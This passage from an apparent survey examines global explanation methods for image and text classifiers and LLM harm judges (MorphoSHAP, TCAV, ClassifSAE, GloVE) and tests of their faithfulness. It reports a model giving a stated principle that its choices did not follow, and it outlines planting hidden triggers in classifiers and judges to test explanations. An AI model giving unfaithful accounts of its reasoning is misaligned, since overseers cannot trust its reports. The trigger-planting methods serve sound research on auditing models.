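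They tested the lists on the convolutional network VGG-19 and the vision transformer ViT-B. The score left after removing the objects shows how much of the evidence the formulas miss.

| Images | Network | Labels the list reproduces (%) | Score left with one sufficient set alone (%) | Score left without the objects in the sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (ADE20K) | VGG-19 | 73.51 | 99.2 | 11.3 |
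| Scenes (ADE20K) | ViT-B | 75.69 | 102.9 | 31.4 |
| Object parts (Pascal-Parts) | VGG-19 | 50.32 | 96.1 | 21.9 |
| Object parts (Pascal-Parts) | ViT-B | 53.49 | 95.5 | 33.9 |

The paper compares the 75.69% with the networks' accuracy of about 90% and concludes that the list explains about 85% of the model's behaviour. That estimate seems too high, because if the list has to reproduce the network's labels, including the wrong ones, its fidelity is 75.69%. The transformer also keeps about a third of its score when all the objects in the sufficient sets are removed, so it must use evidence that isn't in the formulas.

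A complete set of formulas is too long to read. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) put the local explanations into a database and let people ask about them in plain language. A fine-tuned language model translates each question into SQL, the standard database query language, and the program runs it and returns an answer with example images. One question was which objects appear with a sculpture in living rooms, and the answer was walls in 80% of cases and sofas in 60%.

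The database stores each explanation separately, so it keeps the combinations that pooling loses. This helps researchers compare a classifier with people. If annotators say they recognise bedrooms by the bed, a researcher can count the bedroom explanations that contain no bed and look at those images.

The main language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, learned from 50,000 artificial questions based on 24 templates. On 500 new questions of the same kinds, 95.2% of its queries returned the right result, compared with 74.4% for a program with hand-written rules. On a database with different objects and scenes, built from Pascal VOC, it reached 89.6%. But on 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, it reached 35.0%. It got 12% of the informally phrased questions right and none of those with a double negation.

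Nearly all the failed queries still ran and returned something. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, since the model falls back on the nearest query it has learned. But a wrong answer looks just like a right one, so researchers have reason to read the SQL. The accuracy figures also measure only how well the model translates questions. Even a perfectly translated question gets a misleading answer if the explanations in the database are unfaithful.

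All of these methods use a vocabulary set by the people who labelled the images. If the labellers did not outline shadows or captions as separate objects, no formula can include them and no query to GLARE will return them.

### Shapes at fixed scales

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a vocabulary that doesn't depend on the type of object. Their method, MorphoSHAP, describes a class in terms of shapes such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure":

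1. Split the image at each brightness level into connected patches that are darker or lighter than that level, and fill in their holes. The resulting shapes are either separate or nested inside one another.
2. Label each shape by the share of the image it covers, on an eight-point scale from under 1% to at least 50%.
3. Label its geometry as elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex.
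4. Estimate the Shapley value of each shape by replacing different combinations of shapes with grey.
5. Add up the values separately for each size and geometry.

Before the last step, they divide each value by the total of the absolute values in its image, so that every image counts equally. Call the result $v_i$. If $B$ is the set of all shapes with a given size and geometry in $n$ images of a class, the evidence for the class from those shapes is

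$$E^+=\frac1n\sum_{i\in B}\max(v_i,0).$$

The evidence against the class, $E^-$, is the same with $-v_i$ in place of $v_i$.

Keeping the two totals separate stops positive and negative values from cancelling out. Suppose one photograph of a wall clock has two small circles, with values of 0.6 and −0.2, and a second photograph has one, with a value of −0.5. Averaged over the two photographs, the total for small circles is 0.6/2 = 0.30 in favour of the class and (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 against. A single average would be −0.05, which would hide how much small circles matter in both directions.

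Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with other methods on five datasets and three networks. In one test, they restored the shapes of an image from the most to the least important and recorded how quickly the class score recovered. MorphoSHAP had the best average result on four datasets. In the reverse test, which removes shapes, it was best on three. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it scored 0.876 for restoring (higher is better) and 0.126 for removing (lower is better). The other methods' best scores were 0.847 and 0.144.

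These figures are hard to compare because each method restored or removed its own units, so the figures partly reflect the size of those units. A single shape can cover half the image, so restoring it may bring back most of the score at once, whereas a pixel-based method has to restore the same area in small pieces.

The class-level results are less reliable. In the paper's text, rectangles are the main evidence for 46.2% of street signs and 34.3% of wall clocks, but in its table the figures are 10% and 26%, and circles are ahead of rectangles for clocks. The class-level results also depend on fixed geometric rules for naming shapes, which were often wrong when Prabhakaran and colleagues tested them on 493 traffic signs whose true shapes were known. The rules found and named the right shape for 57.00% of the signs overall and 49.5% for circles, compared with 74.44% overall for a trained classifier.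 Some of the clocks' "rectangles" may therefore have been round.

In a user study, 43 participants chose MorphoSHAP's heat map as the clearest explanation in 60.1% of trials, and the next best method's in 24.6%. They could name the object from the part MorphoSHAP highlighted 89.7% of the time, slightly less often than with an established heat-map method (91.7%). This is evidence that the individual explanations are plausible, but participants did not judge the class totals.

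The researchers chose the vocabulary in advance, and it isn't the one people use. A person would say that a wall clock has a face and hands, not that it has a circle covering 5–10% of the image. To compare the classifier with people, researchers could ask annotators to highlight the regions they rely on, then label those regions by size and geometry with the same program. The vocabulary would still have no words for texture or colour, and Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for classifiers that rely on fine texture.

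### Testing a named concept inside the network

A zebra's stripes are neither an object nor a part, and they have no fixed shape. To test for this sort of property, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It looks at the activations in a hidden layer, which are the numbers that the network calculates on the way from the pixels to the label:

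1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped patterns, and some random images for contrast.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept's vector $v_C$.
4. For every image of the class, calculate whether a small step in that direction raises the class score.
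5. Report the share of images for which it does.

If $f(x)$ is the hidden activation for image $x$ and $h_k$ is the function that turns it into the score for class $k$, then

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of the class.

Suppose the hidden layer has only two neurons. Striped images have an average activation of (5, 4) and random images an average of (1, 1). If both groups are equally spread out in all directions, the best separator points along the difference, (4, 3), which is (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. With four zebra photographs, the calculation might look like this:

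| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Change along the "striped" direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.20 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.20 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.52 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the three positive values were tiny, because the score depends only on the sign of each value.

A score of 0.75 also means little on its own. The direction (1, 0), which has nothing to do with stripes, gives the values 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, and therefore the same score, because the gradients for images of one class tend to point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the test with many different sets of random images and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from those of directions trained on random images alone.

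With TCAV, the researcher chooses which concepts to test and supplies example images of each. This suits a comparison with people, because the researcher can collect images of each feature that people name and test it. But TCAV only tests concepts that the researcher has thought of. A researcher who tested "mane", "hooves" and "saddle" on the horse classifier would not find out whether it relied on the photographer's tag. The examples also have to isolate the concept. If all the striped images were photographs of zebras on grass, the direction might represent grass as much as stripes.

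### Discovering concepts without a list

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, use the network to find the concepts. They cut the images of a class into segments of several sizes, run the segments through the network, and group those with similar hidden activations. They treat each group as a candidate concept and test it with TCAV. For images of basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and a researcher listing concepts by hand might easily have left jerseys out.

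*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier into a statement that is true or false of an image. The system combines these statements into rules for each class, then uses causal tests to link the statements to visual concepts.

Someone still has to name what these methods find. A group of segments with orange shirts could be named "jersey", "player" or "orange", and the choice changes the result of a comparison with a human account. It would be sensible to have several people name each group independently, without knowing the class.

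The same approach works for text, where a concept can cover many different words. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, find concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a hidden activation $h$ as a list of concept strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

$$z=\sigma(W^{enc}h+b^{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W^{dec}z+b^{dec}.$$

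The function $\sigma$ keeps the ten largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W^{dec}$ is the direction of one concept.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns whatever helps it to reconstruct the activation, including things that don't affect the label. Le Bail and colleagues' version, ClassifSAE, adds two terms to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SAE}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\mathrm{sparse}}.$$

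The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second measures the error of a simple classifier that reproduces the language model's labels from a small subset of the concepts. This pushes the concepts relevant to the task into that subset. The third penalises concepts that are active in more than 10% of the texts in a training batch. Without it, some concepts were active in most texts and overlapped heavily.

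Each concept then goes to the class in which it is most active relative to its overall average. Suppose a concept has an average strength of 6 in news stories about the world, 1 in sport, and 0.5 each in business and technology. If each class has the same number of stories, the overall average is 2. Dividing each class's average by 2 gives a score of 3 for "World" and at most 0.5 for the other classes, so the concept goes to "World". The concepts assigned to "World" make up the explanation of that class.

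Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on seven language models and four tasks, with 20 concepts each. The table gives the range over the seven models, after averaging over the tasks. ICA (independent component analysis) is a standard statistical method for separating mixed signals. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that are sufficient to recover the model's predictions, and HI-Concept extends it to favour concepts whose removal changes those predictions.

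| Method | Labels unchanged after reconstruction (%) | Labels changed by removing an active concept (%) | Texts in which a concept is active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 93.6–99.8 | 2.4–3.7 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2–98.0 | 0.5–6.6 | 22.5–37.6 |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7 | 7.3–33.8 | 39.2–61.8 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 88.9–98.5 | 2.0–16.0 | 18.4–44.6 |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4 | 9.9–17.6 | 8.1–10.1 |

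A good score in the first column is weak evidence that the concepts explain the decision. ICA scores very well there, although all its concepts are active in every text and removing one rarely changes a label. Le Bail and colleagues took the activations from near the end of each model, where the label is probably almost settled, and many different sets of 20 numbers would therefore preserve it.

The second column is more informative because it counts only texts in which the concept is active. If a concept is active in 10% of texts and removing it changes half of their labels, its effect is 50% on those texts but 5% over the whole dataset. An average can suit rare words better than a sum for the same reason. HI-Concept has the largest effects on most of the models, but its concepts are active in about half of all texts, which makes them hard to name. ClassifSAE's concepts are more specific,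 and training it on the largest model took 14 minutes instead of 84.

Le Bail and colleagues measured how coherent a concept is by using a separate language model to calculate how similar the texts that activate it are. Similar texts may, however, share something other than the cue that activates the concept. They report that ClassifSAE did best for every combination of model and task. Its average scores are the highest for all seven models, but their detailed results for film reviews contain exceptions, such as BERT, for which the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.3096 and ClassifSAE 0.3045.

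One of their examples comes from AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The story reports that Lithuania beat the United States 94–90 in Olympic basketball, but the classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model Pythia-1B, labelled it "World". ClassifSAE found three active concepts. Two belonged to "Sports" and one, which was strongly active, belonged to "World". Le Bail and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to trace the "World" concept to the words "(AFP) AFP", the mark of the news agency Agence France-Presse. They think the mark is linked to "World" because it often appears in "World" stories.

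If they are right, the agency's mark is a spurious cue, like the photographer's tag on the horses. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one story and Le Bail and colleagues themselves call gradient-based attributions noisy. A direct test would be to delete the mark from this story and others like it, add it to sports stories from other sources, and count how many labels change.

The example also shows how a concept's name can hide the cue that activates it. Le Bail and colleagues had GPT-4, another language model, read the 20 texts that activate a concept most strongly and suggest two keywords, such as "Cybersecurity" and "Spam". If the 20 texts for the "World" concept were agency reports about wars and elections, GPT-4 might well suggest "conflict" and "diplomacy". Those keywords would closely match a human account of world news, even if the concept responded mainly to the letters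 "AFP". Whoever names a concept should therefore see which words activate it, as well as the texts they appear in.

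## Writing a language model's judgements out as rules

Organisations increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to evaluate texts, for example to label messages to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Researchers call such a model a judge. One judge, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, reads a message and a short definition of a risk, then answers "Yes" or "No". Its general category of harm covers "content considered generally harmful", which leaves most of the decision to the model. If the judge relies mainly on violent words, it will flag a question about killing weeds and miss a politely worded threat. Anyone who deploys it therefore needs to know whether it uses the same criterion for harm as people do.

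### Asking the model for its own reasons

One way to find out why a language model chose a label is to ask it. Granite Guardian can't explain its labels because IBM designed it to give only yes/no answers. General-purpose models will give reasons, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for them may change the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations reveal. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's data, and recorded its answer and its explanation. Another model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

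$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations helped but most of the errors remained.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let four men die by doing nothing or kill four women by acting. It did nothing, and its explanation was a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it acted. A guideline against active measures would match this explanation, even though the model didn't follow the principle.

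Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used an attribution method to build one-word explanations and trained models to produce them. The models' explanations became more faithful on all three classification tasks, but the training may also have changed how the models decide.

### Explaining one label with "because" and "despite"

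Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, get the reasons from a second model and check them against the judge's behaviour. Their method for single texts is called CLoVE. They illustrate it with the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a judge wrongly labelled harmful:

1. A second language model, the generator, argues for each label in turn and condenses each argument into a few concepts.
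2. LIME, which deletes words and watches the judge's output, finds the words that favour each label. These were "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model acting as verifier decides whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts they don't support.
4. The remaining concepts for the judge's label go after "because", and those for the other label go after "despite".

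The resulting explanation was that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". Most people would call the question harmless because it is about cooking. The explanation suggests the judge also responds to the cooking context, but gives it too little weight. This is more useful than a list with "cut off" at the top because it also shows how to amend the criterion, for example by exempting food preparation.

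### Joining the explanations into a policy

A second method, GloVE, turns many of these explanations into a set of rules for each label:

1. Draw every concept as a point in a graph, grouped by the label it supports, and draw an arrow from each "because" concept to each "despite" concept in the same explanation.
2. Find a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label.
3. Ask a language model for several possible names for the cluster.
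4. Use FactReasoner, a program that estimates how probably one statement follows from another, to pick the name that follows from the most concepts.
5. Replace those concepts with the name, keep their arrows, and repeat with other clusters.
6. Turn each remaining concept into a rule, with the concepts its arrows point to after "despite".

Suppose the judge also labels "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" harmful because of "killing", despite "computing context". GloVE might then merge "killing" and "cutting off heads" into "violent wording", giving the rule "harmful if violent wording, despite culinary context or computing context".

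A rule like this is easy to misread because "despite" introduces a condition, not an exception. The rule applies only to texts that contain violent wording and at least one of the "despite" concepts. If the judge labels another question about butchering fish harmless, the policy will also contain "harmless if culinary context, despite violent wording". A new question with violent wording and a culinary context then satisfies both rules, so they don't determine which label the judge gives it. Someone comparing the judge with people most needs to know the label in these cases.

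The fourth step also favours vague names. "Cutting off heads" implies "violence", but it also implies "something potentially harmful", as does almost every other concept on the harmful side. A name that broad would do well in the count, but the resulting rule, "harmful if potentially harmful", is consistent with any guideline. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the final concepts follow from the original ones, but the bound weakens with every round of merging. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the relevant factor falls to 0.59 after five rounds.

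### How well the rules reproduce the labels

Gajcin and colleagues extracted rules for Granite Guardian and for Llama Guard, a similar judge from Meta, on seven datasets. They compared GloVE with GELPE, which Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From large language models to small logic programs*. GELPE uses a local method to find influential words, records which of them each text contains, and trains a decision tree to predict the model's labels from these records. Each branch of the tree becomes a rule about which words a text contains.

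Fidelity is the share of texts on which the rules give the same label as the judge. For Granite Guardian, GloVE scored between 71% and 98%, and GELPE never did better. For Llama Guard, GELPE scored higher on five of the seven datasets.

Neither comparison shows whether the rules beat a single line that always gives the judge's most frequent label, such as "everything is harmful". That line would score very high on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) lists 100 and 239 prompts for them, all harmful, and *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 of 99.50% and 98.94%. When every prompt is harmful, the share that the judge labels harmful is F1/(2 − F1), so the single line would agree with Llama Guard 3 on 99% and 98% of the prompts.

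The shares for most of the other datasets can be estimated from the fidelity results. If the rules agree with the judge on a share $a$ of the texts and have an F1 score of $F$, the share that both label harmful is

$$\frac{F(1-a)}{2(1-F)}.$$

For Llama Guard on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, GELPE has a fidelity of 63% and an F1 score of 0.08. Llama Guard and GELPE therefore agree on a harmful label for only 1.6% of the prompts and on a harmless label for about 61%. A one-line rule that labels every prompt harmless would have a fidelity of at least 61%. The table gives fidelity in per cent, and its estimates for the one-line rule allow for rounding.

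| Dataset | Granite: GloVE | Granite: GELPE | Granite: one-line rule | Llama: GloVE | Llama: GELPE | Llama: one-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 71–100 | 93 | 97 | 69–100 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 50–69 | 73 | 73 | about 70 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 63–100 | 97 | 99 | about 98 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83 | 71 | 50–63 | 57 | 68 | 73–79 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 50–74 | 70 | 61 | 56–73 |
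| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 99–100 | 97 | 99 | about 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 53–75 | 60 | 63 | 61–63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE clearly beats the one-line rule on OpenAI Moderation and SafeRLHF, and narrowly beats it on BeaverTails. On SimpleSafetyTests, calling everything harmful would score higher than GloVE's 95%, though GELPE scores 22%. For Llama Guard, GloVE narrowly beats the one-line rule on BeaverTails but does worse than it on four other datasets, so there is little evidence that the rules capture how Llama Guard decides.

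The clearest case comes from Gajcin and colleagues' test of GloVE without FactReasoner. On OpenAI Moderation, the resulting rules had an F1 score of zero for Llama Guard, so they missed every text that Llama Guard labelled harmful. They still matched 73% of its labels, while the full version of GloVE matched 56% in the same test.

These estimates are rough because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For Granite Guardian on HarmBench, the paper reports an F1 score of 1.0 alongside a fidelity of 98%, which allows an F1 of at most 0.99. GloVE also did better than the table suggests. On XSTest, its F1 score for Llama Guard was 0.66, while GELPE reached its 63% fidelity by calling almost everything harmless. Reporting fidelity separately for texts the judge labels harmful and those it labels harmless would show this.

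Gajcin and colleagues also consider it a strength of GloVE that its rules handle altered texts better than the judges do. When they surrounded texts from OpenAI Moderation with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points and the rules' accuracy rose by 4. That robustness is useful in a harm detector, but an explanation of a model should make the same mistakes as the model. People would probably ignore the unrelated content, as the rules do, so the rules make the judge seem to decide more like people than it does.

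### Whether readers could use the rules

In a user study, 18 people from the researchers' organisation saw ten XSTest prompts and predicted the judge's label for each. One group had GloVE's rules and the other had GELPE's. The GloVE group got 60% right and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With nine people in each group, that would be about two answers out of 90.

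Both groups were given an explanation, so it is unclear whether either set of rules helped. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by first measuring predictions made without the explanation. Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but with several ratings, one such result could easily arise by chance. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

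### What "verified" means here

CLoVE's verifier uses a language model to check whether the words LIME returns support the concept the generator proposes. For example, "violent language" passes if LIME returns "murder" and "stabbing". This filters out concepts with no basis in the text, but it doesn't show that the judge uses the concept, since "cut off" supports "distressing imagery", "use of a knife" and "violence" about equally well.

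The paper's discussion of earlier work makes the stronger claim that the concepts are causally sufficient to flip the outcome. The published algorithm doesn't test this, since its only intervention on the judge is LIME's deletion of words. One could test "distressing imagery" by giving the judge a question about how to remove the heads of fish neatly, or how to cut off the tops of carrots, and seeing which change alters the label.

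The check also has LIME's weaknesses. When Agiollo and colleagues applied seven local methods to the same models on nine datasets, the methods differed widely on which words mattered. Replacing LIME with another of the seven would probably change the list of words, and therefore which concepts pass.

Every concept starts as an argument by the generator, which is a more serious limitation for a comparison with people. If the judge reacts to capital letters or to a particular brand name, the generator is unlikely to give this as a reason, and the verifier can't add it. The policy therefore consists of reasons that a language model tends to produce, and people are likely to find these sensible. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But if a judge can only answer yes or no, there may be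 no alternative to an outside generator.

A stricter test is to put a known rule into a model and see whether the method finds it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) runs this test on other rule-extraction methods, with triggers ranging from a single condition to combinations of conditions. One could train a copy of a harm judge to label every message that mentions a certain town as harmful, then check whether the town appears in GloVE's rules.

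### Setting the policy beside a human account

Written guidelines are the most readily available human account of how a judge should decide. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes ten categories of requests that sound harmful but aren't, including homonyms, figurative language, safe targets and safe contexts. IBM used these categories to generate training examples, so they also show what the developers wanted the judge to learn. The fish question belongs under safe contexts, and a rule that labels it harmful despite the cooking context contradicts that category.

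To compare a whole policy with the guidelines, several people who don't know which judge each rule came from could match each rule to a guideline and mark the rule as consistent, contradictory or not covered. They would also need to list the guidelines that no rule reflects. Each rule should count in proportion to the number of messages it applies to, because one contradictory rule may affect a thousand messages and ten consistent ones only a handful.

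For a closer comparison, annotators could label the same messages and write down their reasons for and against each label before anyone extracts the judge's rules. Researchers could then cluster the human and machine concepts together, so that matching concepts get the same name, and count how often each one follows "because" or "despite". If ten messages mention cooking, and "culinary context" follows "because" in all ten human explanations but "despite" in six of the judge's, then the judge and people notice the same feature but weigh it differently.

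Nobody appears to have made either comparison for harm labels. Gajcin and colleagues compare their rules with the judges' labels, the datasets' own labels and GELPE's rules, but not with written guidelines or annotators' reasons. *Poly-Guard* (2025) starts from written policies, but it tests whether judges give the right labels. On its data based on the EU's data protection regulation, average recall was 80% for Granite Guardian 5B and 33% for Llama Guard 3 8B. These figures don't show which features either judge relies on.

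The closest work is on which of two answers a judge prefers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* looks for unknown features behind language models' preferences, which can differ from people's. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, by Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, uses one method to explain the preferences of both humans and language-model judges. The method finds concepts that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones, then fits a regression model that shows how each concept affects the choice. Applying it to harm labels from annotators and from a judge would give two sets of weights for the same list of concepts.

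## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

If an explanation is wrong about the model, we can't learn how the model decides from whether the explanation matches the human account. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a radiologist who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if told that the model based it on the same patch of tissue she had picked out. If the explanation is wrong, the model may have used something else, such as the make of the scanner, and she would be trusting the diagnosis because of a coincidence.

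Only experiments on the model can show whether an explanation is true of it. People can't tell by judging whether the explanation looks right. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use statistical patterns that nobody knows about, so an expert may reject a correct explanation. And if researchers drop the explanations that look odd before comparing the rest with how people decide, they will get a good match whatever the model does. The three experiments below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

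### Deleting the listed words

If a classifier relies on the words in a class's list, deleting them should make it less confident of the class. The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Mor and colleagues adapted to word lists:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}^k=\frac{1}{k+1}\;\underset{d}{\operatorname{avg}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[\hat f(d)-\hat f(d^{\,i})\bigr].$$

Here $\hat f(d)$ is the classifier's probability that text $d$ belongs to the class, and $d^{\,i}$ is $d$ without the first $i$ words on the list. The average is over all texts that the classifier puts in the class.

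Suppose a message has a spam probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.70 without "prize", to 0.65 without "prize" and "free", and to 0.40 without "prize", "free" and "winner". The drops from 0.90 are therefore 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50. The AOPC is the average of these three drops and the zero drop for the intact message, which is (0 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.2375.

AOPC is also higher when a list puts its strongest words first. In the example, removing "winner" lowered the probability by 0.25, "prize" by 0.20 and "free" by 0.05. If each word had the same effect in any order, the list "winner", "prize", "free" would score 0.30.

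A value like 0.2375 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Mor and colleagues used a list made without local explanations, which ranks each word by the share of texts containing it that the classifier puts in the class. Their probabilistic score beat this baseline. Before comparing the model with people, it would also help to delete from the texts the words that people named but the model's list lacks. If the classifier's probability for the class falls sharply, the list is missing cues that both the model and people use.

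A correct list can still have a low AOPC. If only a quarter of the messages contain any of the three words, the average falls to about 0.06, even though the words matter just as much where they occur. Researchers can correct for this by also reporting the figure for texts that contain a listed word. Redundant cues are harder to correct for. If either "prize" or "winner" is enough to keep the probability at 0.90, deleting "prize" alone doesn't lower it, so a list that contains only "prize" scores zero.

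### The trouble with texts that have holes in them

The main objection to deletion is that it produces texts unlike anything the model was trained on. "Claim your today" isn't a message anyone would send. If the model gives it a low spam probability, that may be because "free prize" was the evidence, or because the model behaves unpredictably on broken sentences.

The way a word is removed affects the result. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested several versions of LIME on models whose cues they knew. On average, LIME found the cues less often when it erased words than when it replaced them with a marker. A marker for unknown words mostly worked better than BERT's marker for hidden words, perhaps because the unknown-word marker had appeared in the models' training data for the task.

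Researchers can answer the objection in several ways. The easiest is to delete the same number of other words from the same texts, matched for frequency and part of speech. Both versions of the texts are then disrupted about equally, so the difference between the two drops is better evidence than either drop alone.

Another way to remove a cue is to have a language model replace it, as the anchor algorithm does. The text stays readable, but the replacement may act as the same cue. For example, a filter that reacts to "prize" may also react to "reward".

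A third approach, remove and retrain, takes the words out of the training texts too and trains a new model, so that texts without those words are normal for it. But the new model is not the one under test. If the filter from the earlier example is retrained without the archive stamp, it will learn to use "prize" instead and may be just as accurate. The stamp would then look unimportant, although the original filter relied on it.

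Mor and colleagues' insertion test, which produced the hand sanitiser result, avoids broken texts. The table shows how much accuracy fell for four more of their added sentences, each with a listed word and then with a substitute that should have mattered about as little to a reader.

| Added sentence | Fall with the listed word (%) | Fall with the substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I was a bit *disappointed* / *unsatisfied* with this game's performance. | 32 | 2 |
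| It is just a *small* / *usual* item. | 60 | 8 |
| People should *support* / *back* others more. | 62 | 1 |
| People shouldn't fret over this *crisis* / *situation*. | 62 | 2 |

Across their eight sentences, the listed words cut accuracy by 32% to 62% and the alternatives by at most 8%. This is good evidence that the listed words influence the model. A person would take "disappointed" and "unsatisfied" as much the same complaint, but the test shows that one has a strong effect on the model and the other has hardly any, which the list alone would not show. But the researchers wrote the sentences by hand, and eight sentences are too few to show how often the listed words have such large effects.

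### Scrambling the model's weights

A list can pass a deletion test even if nobody looked at the model to make it. For example, someone who guessed that spam filters react to "prize" would often be right. To test whether an explanation method draws on what the model has learned, one can erase what the model has learned and run the method again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on the training.

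Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of an image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made new heat maps at each stage. Some methods' maps soon stopped resembling the originals, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back through the network, changed little and still traced the object's outlines, which any edge detector can find without having learned to recognize objects.

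To apply the same test to a class's word list, one scrambles the classifier, explains the same texts with the same method, and counts how many words the old and new lists share. Two random lists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 share 0.4 words on average, so an overlap of 15 would suggest that the list depends little on what the classifier learned. A TF-IDF list would clearly fail the test, because it comes from word counts alone and would not change at all. Yet TF-IDF did almost as well as Rönnqvist and colleagues' method on their measures of distinctiveness and coverage.

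Scrambling a model's weights can only rule out explanation methods. A method that gave the true scores with their signs reversed would pass the test, because its output would change completely when the weights changed. Haufe and colleagues list the test as a variation on the usual measures of faithfulness, which they do not think can establish that an explanation is correct.

The old result still matters because other tests can favour a method that fails this one. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, had 166 people judge an image classifier with the help of heat maps from LIME, Guided Backpropagation or Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation had the best results on mathematical measures of properties such as fidelity and robustness. Grad-CAM helped people most in judging how well the classifier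 worked, and the three methods did not differ in how much people trusted them or how satisfied people were with them. Choosing by the mathematical measures alone would have meant choosing Guided Backpropagation, even though its maps barely changed when the network's trained weights were randomised.

### Planting a cue in a text classifier

The most demanding test is to build a model whose cue is known and see whether the method finds it. Bastings and colleagues did this for text as follows:

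1. Take a collection of labelled texts and add 20% more, made by inserting invented words into existing texts. In the added texts, the invented words alone determine the label.
2. Train one model on the enlarged collection and another on the original.
3. Test both on new texts in which only the invented words predict the label. The first model should get nearly all of them right and the second about half.
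4. Explain the first model's predictions and check whether the invented words come out on top.

The third step makes the test convincing. Models trained with the planted words labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained without them got 50%. No other words could have helped, so the planted words must have been the evidence. Training with the planted words lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

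Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue: a single word, a word that counted only if another word was present, and a pair of words whose order gave the label. They planted each kind in short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments, making nine combinations. The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network. For a two-word cue, precision is calculated from only the top two words.

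| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
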